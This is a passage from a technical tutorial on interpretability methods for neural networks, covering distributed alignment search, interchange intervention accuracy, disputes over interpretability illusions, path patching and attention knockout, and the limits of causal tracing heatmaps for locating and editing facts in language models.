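and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. For the input p = 0, q = 1, the cells hold −0.34 and 0.94. For p = 1, q = 1, they hold 0.60 and 1.28.

Each cell mixes p and q, so the patch fails if we treat the first cell as storing p. Copying 0.60 into that cell in the run on (0, 1) gives a sum of only 1.54, which is too low for the output to be true. If we rotate the two cells by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

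Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation in larger networks. It replaces the part of a state that lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{dest}} + PP^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{dest}})$$

The columns of P are k perpendicular unit vectors. The formula copies the source's values along those directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. If k equals the size of the state, the formula patches the whole state.

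1. Write down the hypothesised algorithm: compute b = f1(x1, x2), then t = f2(b, x3).
2. Choose a state to examine and a number of directions, k.
3. Draw pairs of inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the answer after swapping b. For a destination (x1, x2, x3) and a source whose intermediate result is b', the answer is f2(b', x3).
4. Start with random directions, run the patched network, and compute a loss that is high when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability.
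5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to lower the loss. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. When the loss stops falling, test the directions on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the algorithm's answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network's patched answer}_n = \text{algorithm's answer}_n\right]$$

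If the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that predicts what happens when someone changes the internal values as well as the inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of interventions on which the two agree, so a score below 100% measures how closely the algorithm approximates a causal abstraction. Guessing scores about 50% on a task with two equally common answers and about 2% on a task with 50.

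The researcher has to set k, the size of the subspace, before the search. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the search for several sizes and keeps the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn the size along with the directions. A researcher can also look for several variables at once, each in its own subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this version, with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

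### Looking for tokens inside the subspace

A high IIA for b doesn't prove that the model represents b abstractly. In the two-hop task, a subspace that holds both x1 and x2 would also give a high IIA, because swapping the pair also produces f2(b', x3). Geiger and colleagues tested for this and got opposite results in two networks.

The first network receives four random vectors, w, x, y and z, and outputs whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". The natural algorithm computes the two equalities and compares them. DAS found subspaces for both equalities in the network's first layer with an IIA of 1.00. A search limited to sets of individual neurons reached 0.60.

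Geiger and colleagues then held the first rotation fixed and searched the "w equals x" subspace for a smaller one that carried the identity of w. Swapping this smaller subspace should give the answer for the new w with the old x. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was at most 0.51, no better than guessing. The "w equals x" subspace behaved as if it stored whether w and x were equal, without separate codes for the two objects.

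The second network was BERT, trained on the entailment task that Geiger, Richardson and Potts used in 2020. DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words at layer 9, again with an IIA of 1.00. But this time the search for word identities inside the subspace succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The apparent relation was the identities of the two words stored together, which a researcher who stopped after the first search would have mistaken for an intermediate result.

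In the two-hop task, the same check involves looking for directions inside the b subspace that carry x1 alone. Suppose the destination begins with "Barack's wife" and the source with "George's mother". Swapping b should give 1925, the answer for "George's mother", while swapping only x1 should give 1946, the answer for "George's wife". If patching only some directions in the subspace reliably produces answers like 1946, the subspace contains "George" as well as Barbara.

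Geiger and colleagues computed their scores on the same data they used to find the rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the equality experiment with separate test data and saw a similar pattern across the layers. They also sampled 1,280,000 inputs and found no two that produced the same hidden state. The network therefore retains some trace of the inputs' identities, even though no rotation could swap them. A failed search inside the subspace shows only that the later layers don't respond to x1 along any direction the search could find, not that every trace of x1 is gone.

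### Swapping b while x2 stays fixed

In the non-tree task, the algorithm can predict an answer that no whole-state patch aims for. Number the tokens from 1 to 50. Let the destination be (3, 7, 4) with f1(3, 7) = 12, and let the source begin with (9, 5) with f1(9, 5) = 31. If all the information about x1 and x2 passes through the patched state, the predictions are:

| What the patch replaces | Predicted answer |
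|---|---|
| Nothing | f2(12, 7, 4) |
| The whole state, so both b and x2 | f2(31, 5, 4) |
| b only | f2(31, 7, 4) |
| The direct copy of x2 only | f2(12, 5, 4) |
| x1 only, if the state holds the tokens separately | f2(f1(9, 7), 7, 4) |

With random tables, any two of these answers agree only about one time in 50, so the network's output usually identifies which row applies.

In the row for b alone, the network can have learned f2(31, 7, 4) only if some x1 combines with 7 to give 31, because otherwise no input leads to that table entry. With 50 tokens, such an x1 exists for about 64% of the possible combinations. A researcher should discard the others, as well as any combination that requires a table entry missing from the training data.

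This test is relevant to Chang and colleagues' model, whose x2 column seemed to hold a code for the pair (b, x2). If the codes for different pairs have nothing in common, joining part of the code for (31, 5) to part of the code for (12, 7) doesn't produce the code for (31, 7). DAS might still find directions that work on its training pairs, but they should fail on new ones. If the patch gives f2(31, 7, 4) on new pairs, the model can combine a b from one context with an x2 from another, as we would expect of an abstracted b.

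It would remain possible that the last column has its own copy of x2 from an earlier layer, while the patched subspace holds the tokens 9 and 5 and a later layer computes 31 from them. The search for x1 inside the subspace can detect this, because swapping in 9 alone would then produce f2(f1(9, 7), 7, 4).

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

DAS can also succeed with directions that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The three internal cells hold x, 0 and x, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore

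$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The third cell carries the signal. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

Now suppose the destination run has x = 1 and the source run has x = 5, so their cells hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines the first two cells equally. The runs differ along this direction only because of the first cell, but the patch spreads the difference over both cells, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced x. However, the patch didn't change the third cell, which carries x to the output in a normal run.

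Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of "John and Mary" sentences as Zhang and Nanda. They searched layer 8, at the last token, for a single direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second. They did this once in the MLP's internal activations and once in the whole state. Their score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

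| Patch at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned MLP direction had a sizeable effect, although patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the state, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space can't affect its output. This leaves many dimensions that could contribute to a misleading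 direction. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these cases reflect how networks distribute information, and argue that the check for disconnected parts also rules out good directions.

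The example is the third cell of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of its direction that can reach the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the cell keeps 20% of its effect and appears to fail.

This figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output becomes 5 and the third cell passes. Rescaling therefore makes the loss smaller, not larger, as a footnote in the reply claims. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in this network can reach the output and both patches use it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good direction keeps. The copying network is too small for the check to distinguish the two directions, with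 or without rescaling. GPT-2's MLP has 768 directions that reach the output, so the objection doesn't necessarily apply to the figures in the table.

Wu and colleagues' argument about the size of the effect is better. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction when the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model gives the same answer with almost the same confidence. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect like this one would be enough to change the answer.

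Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that made GPT-2 XL output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, a practice Wu and colleagues say they wouldn't endorse. Such a direction only has to reproduce one known answer, so it may not represent anything that applies to other facts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a real mechanism. The copying network can be read as computing x − x + x, and so as containing more than one copy of x. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating its cells would swap the roles of the good and misleading directions. They argue that the same rotation in a transformer would require mixing attention heads with MLPs, which seem to have different functions.

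The two groups agree more about practice. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the whole state at layer 8 gave an IIA of about 70%, and the MLP activations gave 4%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything in a column passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch. The x2 states in a causal map are already residual stream states, so the dormant MLP pathway is less of a risk there than in a search inside an MLP.

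### When part of a state does more than the whole

Searching in the residual stream still leaves some problems. In the table above, patching only the learned direction changed 74.8% of answers, while patching the whole state changed 54.8%, even though the whole state contains that direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source and destination states, and let w measure how strongly the logit difference responds to a small change in each direction. For small changes, the effects of a part and of everything outside it add up to the effect of the whole:

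$$w^{\top}\Delta = w^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta + w^{\top}(I - PP^{\top})\Delta$$

Patching part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it only if patching the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. If Δ is (1, 1) and w is (3, −1), patching the whole state has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2, while patching the first coordinate alone has an effect of 3. The first coordinate need not represent the concept more purely for this to happen.

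For one pair of inputs, the same approximation gives the largest effect that any single direction can have. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, it is

$$\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2\cos\theta}$$

times the effect of the whole state. At 60 degrees this is 1.5, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more likely, so the search has a reason to pick directions near this maximum.

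In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed movie reviews with words such as "great" or "terrible". At the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input, patching along a DAS direction had 3.0 times that effect. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz found in fourteen models that most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the effect of changing the input instead of producing ever larger effects.

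In their tests inside the network, DAS with the usual loss had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most sites, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. A DAS heatmap can therefore have bright cells where an ordinary heatmap is dark, and those cells aren't evidence that the model keeps b there. IIA can hide the excess because it counts changed answers, so when the whole-state patch already changes the answer, a larger effect from DAS doesn't raise the count.

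### Maps that can fit any network

DAS assumes that b lies in a linear subspace that a rotation can isolate. A network might encode b nonlinearly, so one could replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible function. A patch would then apply this function to the state, swap some of the resulting coordinates and apply the inverse.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this freedom makes the test uninformative. If the function can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different states, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer. Roughly, a complex enough function can identify the input from the state, compute b itself, and return a patched state that gives the required answer, in which case the researcher credits the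 network with the function's computation.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. With a reversible neural network in place of the rotation, they reached an IIA of over 80% on the equality task in randomly initialised networks. On the repeated-names task, they reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia language models. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that can't do the task. On the equality task, rotations scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, but reversible networks did almost equally well in every layer, so a heatmap made with them would not show where the state is located.

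Rotations gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear codes but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The IIA of rotations sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that rotations can also learn some of the task.

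Many different algorithms can align with the same network (Méloux and colleagues, 2025, cited by Sutter and colleagues), and this remains true with rotations. In the BERT experiment, an algorithm that stores the relation between the two words had an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9, but one that stores only the identity of the first word reached 0.93 to 0.96. Either score would look convincing alone. A researcher who claims that a model computes b should therefore run the same search for x1, for x2 and for the pair, and report all the scores.

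### Which column the last position reads

The remaining tests examine the attention connections between columns, to find out whether the last column reads x2's state or x1's.

Path patching changes what one component receives from another while leaving other connections alone. Makelov and colleagues list it as an extension of activation patching and credit it to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2023). To test the route from the x2 column to the last column, a researcher saves the x2 states from the source run and then repeats the destination run, giving the saved states only to attention in the last column when it reads the x2 column. Every other component receives the destination run's original x2 states.

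Attention knockout needs no second input. Before a layer's softmax, the researcher sets the last column's attention score for the x2 column to minus infinity. This makes the attention weight zero, so no information passes directly from the x2 column to the last column in that layer. If the model then no longer produces the answer, it needed that connection.

Suppose the source differs from the destination only in x1, and the researcher treats each route in all layers at once. The idealised models then predict:

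| Route | Path patching, if gathered in x2's column | Path patching, if read separately | Knockout, if gathered in x2's column | Knockout, if read separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to last column | No effect | New answer | No effect | Answer lost |
| x2 to last column | New answer | No effect | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| x1 to x2 | New answer | No effect | Answer lost | No effect |

We can separate the two explanations by blocking the direct route from x1 to the last column and, in a separate run, the route from x1 to x2. If the model still answers correctly without the first route but fails without the second, it gathers information from both tokens before that information reaches the last column. Blocking the route from x2 to the last column can't separate the explanations, because the model uses x2 in both cases.

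Both methods have weaknesses. Attention weights add up to 1, so removing a column increases the rest. If the x2 column had a weight of 0.6, the others grow by a factor of 2.5, which may itself change the answer. In an ordinary sentence, information can also bypass a blocked route through the words in between. Blocking attention from the last column to "wife" does little if information about Michelle has already reached the "is" column. Neither method reveals the form of the information, since b and a pair of tokens can take the same route.

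Combining routes with DAS can show more specifically where a variable is written. Wu and colleagues searched for the name-position variable at several points within layer 8 of GPT-2. The IIA was about 11% in the state entering the layer, 48% in the attention output and 69% in the state leaving the layer, so that layer's attention wrote most of the variable. No single attention head scored above 0%, so testing the heads one at a time would have missed the variable. Even the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. Making the same comparison in the x2 column of a two-hop model could show whether attention brings in a finished b or the MLP above it computes b from the two tokens.

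### Controls for a claim about b

Testing on held-out inputs helps detect directions that only fit their training pairs. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the flexible functions failed on the task with names when the test sentences used names absent from training. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. For the two-hop task, a researcher can hold out some x1 tokens from the search and test on questions that contain them, provided the model answers those questions correctly. Holding out some values of b is a stricter test, because the directions must then transfer intermediate results that were not used to find them.

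Running the search on an untrained network of the same size shows how much the search can achieve alone. Geiger and colleagues ran this control with rotations on the equality task. IIA stayed at chance in small random networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Transformer states are large, so the control is worth running even for rotations. A researcher can also keep the trained model and replace f1 in the hypothesised algorithm with a newly shuffled table. If DAS finds this invented b almost as well as the real one, the score reflects the power of the search.

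The effect of patching the whole state is a reference for the size of the learned patch's effect. In the two-hop task, patching the whole state and patching b alone should produce the same answer, so their effects are easy to compare. In the non-tree task, they should produce the same answer only when the source and destination share x2, so the comparison should use those pairs. If the learned patch has a larger effect than the whole-state patch, the excess shouldn't count as evidence for b, and it is better to train the patch with a loss that targets the whole-state effect.

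Finally, the researcher should commit to a linear map, a location and a number of directions before seeing the test results. The researcher can even choose the directions without running any patches, by averaging the x2 states for each value of b and taking the subspace spanned by the differences between those averages. With 50 values of b, this subspace has at most 49 dimensions. It comes from the states alone, so it can't have been chosen for its effect on the answer. The evidence for an abstracted b is much stronger than any bright cell could provide if swapping the subspace gives f2(b', x2, x3) on new non-tree questions, the same procedure fails in an untrained network, and a search for x1 inside the subspace finds nothing.

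## How cells of the map mislead

In Meng and colleagues' heatmap of factual recall, the brightest cells are in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Other researchers have since traced similar prompts in newer models, sorted the prompts by type, and checked whether the bright layers are the best ones to edit. Their results, along with tests on simpler tasks, show that a model can rely on a state whose cell is dark, and that bright cells often mean less than they seem to.

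### Dark cells that matter

A model should complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". If two of its layers can each supply Merkel's language, corrupting the MLP output of just one leaves the answer intact, so both cells of the map are dark. Both layers may supply the language in every run, or one may supply it only when the other's output is missing, as backup heads do. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this kind of self-repair the hydra effect.

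Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for this redundancy in LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. They used 2,000 factual prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. For each prompt they searched for a minimal set of layers that have to process the subject's tokens before the model can answer:

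1. Find the earliest layer after which the subject needs no further processing. To test a layer, copy the subject's states from there into all higher layers and check that the model still answers "German".
2. Run a prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and save its states.
3. Pass Merkel's embeddings through a few chosen layers only. At every skipped layer, fill the subject's columns with the states from the Gates run, so that later columns can't read anything about Merkel there.
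4. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Continue from the last chosen layer, skipping as many layers as possible each time.

On average, the subject was ready after layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen, though some facts took until layer 15 or 20. The minimal sets averaged 5.9 members in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embeddings, and many had gaps.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue into higher layers. For 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, it found a different set of layers that also produced the answer. These alternative sets were longer and ended at higher layers, on average layer 13.9 in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of one set to the end of the other also produced the answer.

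These figures show what the models can do when patched. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use the alternative layers in a normal run or whether those layers are left over from training. The depth of the alternative layers also depends on the patch. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's most recent state instead of Gates's, the alternative layers ended about three to four layers later.

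Redundancy between layers is mainly a problem for maps of MLP or attention outputs. A whole-state patch replaces everything the lower layers have added to that column, so if two of those layers wrote the same result there, the patch replaces both copies. Whole-state maps can mislead when the copies are in different columns. For example, if the "wife" and "is" columns both hold Michelle by layer 6, corrupting one leaves the copy in the other intact.

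A cell can also be dark because the model needs several states from the same column. Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers the subject's finished state but replaced the subject's states in all lower layers with counterfactual ones. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%, so later columns must often have needed something from the subject's lower-layer states too. The finished state was still necessary, since overwriting it and everything above it in the subject's columns broke the answer in more than 99% of cases. Denoising a single state could therefore miss its importance.

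Patching several states at once addresses both problems. Corrupting them together exposes copies, and restoring them together reveals states that are needed in combination.

### When noising and denoising disagree

Comparing the two directions of patching can show where joint patches are worth trying. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the gap between them as an interaction effect. If Y is the score of a run and M is the patched component, then

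$$\text{interaction} = \underbrace{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean, corrupted } M)}_{\text{effect of noising}} - \underbrace{\left[Y(\text{corrupted, clean } M) - Y(\text{corrupted})\right]}_{\text{effect of denoising}}$$

If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the interaction is +1 when a correct answer requires both M and another component, and −1 when either is enough.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of denoising and noising for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 pairs of the "John and Mary" sentences. A name mover, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, had the largest denoising effect. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, because the rest of the model could largely work without it. A researcher who used only noising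 would rank this head twelfth.

Denoising missed other heads. The corrupted sentences contained three different names, so the heads that help detect a repeated name had no repetition to detect, and restoring one of them alone had almost no effect. Nine such heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising.

The size of the disagreement depends on the task. For choosing a singular or plural verb, where the two inputs differ by one word, the rank correlation between the two orderings of heads was 0.996. It was 0.51 for the name sentences above and fell to 0.15 for the same sentences in GPT-2 medium. The researchers prove a bound that helps explain this:

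$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\kappa$$

Here δ_M is the change that the new input causes in M's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses M, and κ is the greatest curvature of the score between the runs. When the inputs are similar, both changes are small. If the later computation is linear over that range, κ and the interaction are both zero. For a two-hop map, this is another reason to change x1 alone before changing x1 and x2 together.

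The bound is also a reason for caution about benchmarks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from written programs, and 99 had essentially no interaction. A patching method that does well on such models may mislead in a trained one.

Using each pair of inputs in both roles makes the average noising and denoising maps identical, and it also hides interactions between states. With the logit difference as the score, swapping the two inputs exactly reverses the sign of the interaction, so the average is zero however strongly the states interact. Researchers can instead measure the size of the interaction for each pair.

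A clear negative interaction doesn't show which component is the backup. Four backup heads in GPT-2 small had negative interactions, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name movers, three of the four showed little sign of standing in for them, as their effects barely changed. The effect of another head, which had almost no interaction on its own, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, so only the joint patch revealed it as a backup.

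Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. Because the size and even the sign of their contribution depend on the circuit, a map of single components can't represent it with one number per cell.

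Testing every pair of states in the same layer takes little compute for a three-token task. Each layer has three pairs of columns, so an eight-layer model needs 24 extra runs per input pair. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the same test takes 2,160 runs, so it makes more sense to test only the cells where noising and denoising disagree.

### Bright cells that depend on unnatural states

A patch can also produce the expected answer by putting the model into a state that no ordinary input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues explain how easily this happens when a patch replaces only part of a state. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from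 the origin and so outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

This is often harmless. If the next layer is insensitive to the direction in which the state has moved, its output doesn't change. It is harmful when the new state activates something that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues build a small network to show this. It decides between classes A and B using three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and it chooses A if their sum is above zero. The inputs to the units are

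$$0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5, \qquad h_2 - 0.5, \qquad h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$$

The natural A states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), activate the first and second units respectively. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. The third unit is inactive for all four states.

Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs A, but only the third unit is active, and the network never produces A this way on natural inputs. In the other B state, the same patch produces A through the first unit, as a natural A would. Counting correct answers would not distinguish the two cases.

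An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal to the network, the patched state that activates the third unit still gives class A while the signal is weak. But the network switches to class C when the signal reaches 0.75, rather than 1 as it would without the patch. They therefore recommend testing a patch in several contexts.

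Copying a whole state avoids the most obvious version of the problem because the copied vector occurred in a natural run, but its combination with the states in the other columns may still be new. For example, a patched run can have Merkel's state from layer 10 in the subject's column while the last column already contains information about Gates.

It is hard to find out how often this matters, since nobody knows which successful patches in a real model worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small and three larger models to create cases where they did know. They set the pathways' thresholds just above the highest value that any of their natural test prompts produced, so those prompts never turned the pathways on, but a patch that pushed the model beyond its usual range could. To see whether a successful patch depended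 on a pathway, they switched the pathway off and checked whether the answer changed.

Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones failed to detect patches that worked through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. When the models chose between "he" and "she", distance to nearby natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning that patches that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the state is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

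A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each patched run while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the logit difference disappears, the patch depended on unnatural activity. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their activations was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

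By this test, none of the successful whole-state patches in unmodified models depended on out-of-range activity, across eleven combinations of model and task. This is reassuring for heatmaps, but the test has limits. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that only combined neuron activations unnaturally. The test also covers only MLP neurons in the last column. The tasks were verb agreement, pronouns and the "John and Mary" sentences, so the result may not carry over to factual recall or two-hop questions.

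Patches optimised by a search deserve less trust. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes in the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search cut this share to below 5%. Even in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when the search excluded the ordinary DAS direction and the state's main direction of variation, about 30% of the remaining successes in verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen treat these suspicious results only as candidates, since later layers may also react to the test itself.

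### Maps that average over different kinds of prompt

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 prompts that Meng and colleagues based their conclusions on. GPT-2 XL completes all of them correctly, but they judged that it probably relies on shortcuts like the look of a name for 510 of them, and that 365 are about facts too obscure for it to have memorised.

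They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. A prompt counted as exact recall if the model's answer was correct and stable across rewordings, the fact was well known, and no shortcut was apparent. To find shortcuts, they wrote prompts about invented people, whose birthplaces the model can't know, and kept those that still got a stable answer. Unstable answers counted as guesses. Another set contained ordinary text with no fact to complete.

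| Type of prompt | Where restoring a state in GPT-2 XL matters most |
|---|---|
| Exact recall | MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the subject's last token |
| Shortcut | No position stands out |
| Guess | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |

Only exact recall prompts clearly reproduced the peak that Meng and colleagues found at the subject's last token. Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 exact recall prompts with 340 where the model used a shortcut and 330 where it guessed. The map again showed the peak, although 67% of the prompts were not exact recall. Saynova and colleagues don't claim that Meng and colleagues' map came from such a mixture. But a reader of the mixed map would conclude that the model looks up a stored fact at the subject's last token, and most of the prompts don't support that conclusion.

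A minority of prompts can determine the pattern. If restoring a cell recovers 24% of the lost probability in a third of the prompts and 3% in the rest, the average is 10%. The cell stands out as long as no other cell has a consistent effect, and the average doesn't show that the model barely uses it in two thirds of the prompts.

Blocking attention also separated the types of prompt. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the probability of the predicted word fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. A small classifier could also predict the type of prompt from an individual trace. Given only the tracing effects at three positions in GPT-2 XL, it chose the right one of four types 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

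Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts, and the traces also vary with how probable the predicted word is. Still, the late peak at the last token is much smaller for exact recall than for guesses, so a strong late peak in a map of facts may mean the model doesn't know many of them.

The layer with the largest effect varies from fact to fact, even among facts the model knows. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Editing methods based on the average map change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but many of the facts had their largest effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and a map averaged over all 652 would describe those poorly.

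For the two-hop task, a researcher who controls the training data can make separate maps for questions the model saw in training and for new combinations. With a pretrained model, the researcher can instead find the layer with the largest effect for each prompt and plot a histogram of those layers. If the histogram has two peaks, the map averaged over prompts probably mixes two mechanisms.

### Bright cells as places to edit

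Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which rewrites one fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. They reasoned that if a map shows where a model holds a fact, that seems the natural place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing, for each fact, how strong the tracing effect was at a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked.

In one of their examples, the edit should make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They measured the edit's success as the increase in the probability of "Sweden" divided by the largest possible increase. For tracing, they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time and measured the share of the probability lost to noise that this recovered, taking the largest value at any token.

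At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. Across all tested layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in editing success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of what the choice of layer explains. With so little variation elsewhere, tracing had little to predict. But the conclusion also holds for measures that can vary more. Hase and colleagues tried three more editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage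 points.

Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a noisy subject, a task close to causal tracing itself. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success. It was still better to choose the layer to edit without using the individual fact's trace.

Hase and colleagues view causal tracing as answering a different question from model editing, rather than as wrong. Tracing shows which states carry information about the fact during a run, while editing tests which weights one can change to make the model answer differently. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that activation patching finds where information takes effect, which may be a component that only routes or collects it.

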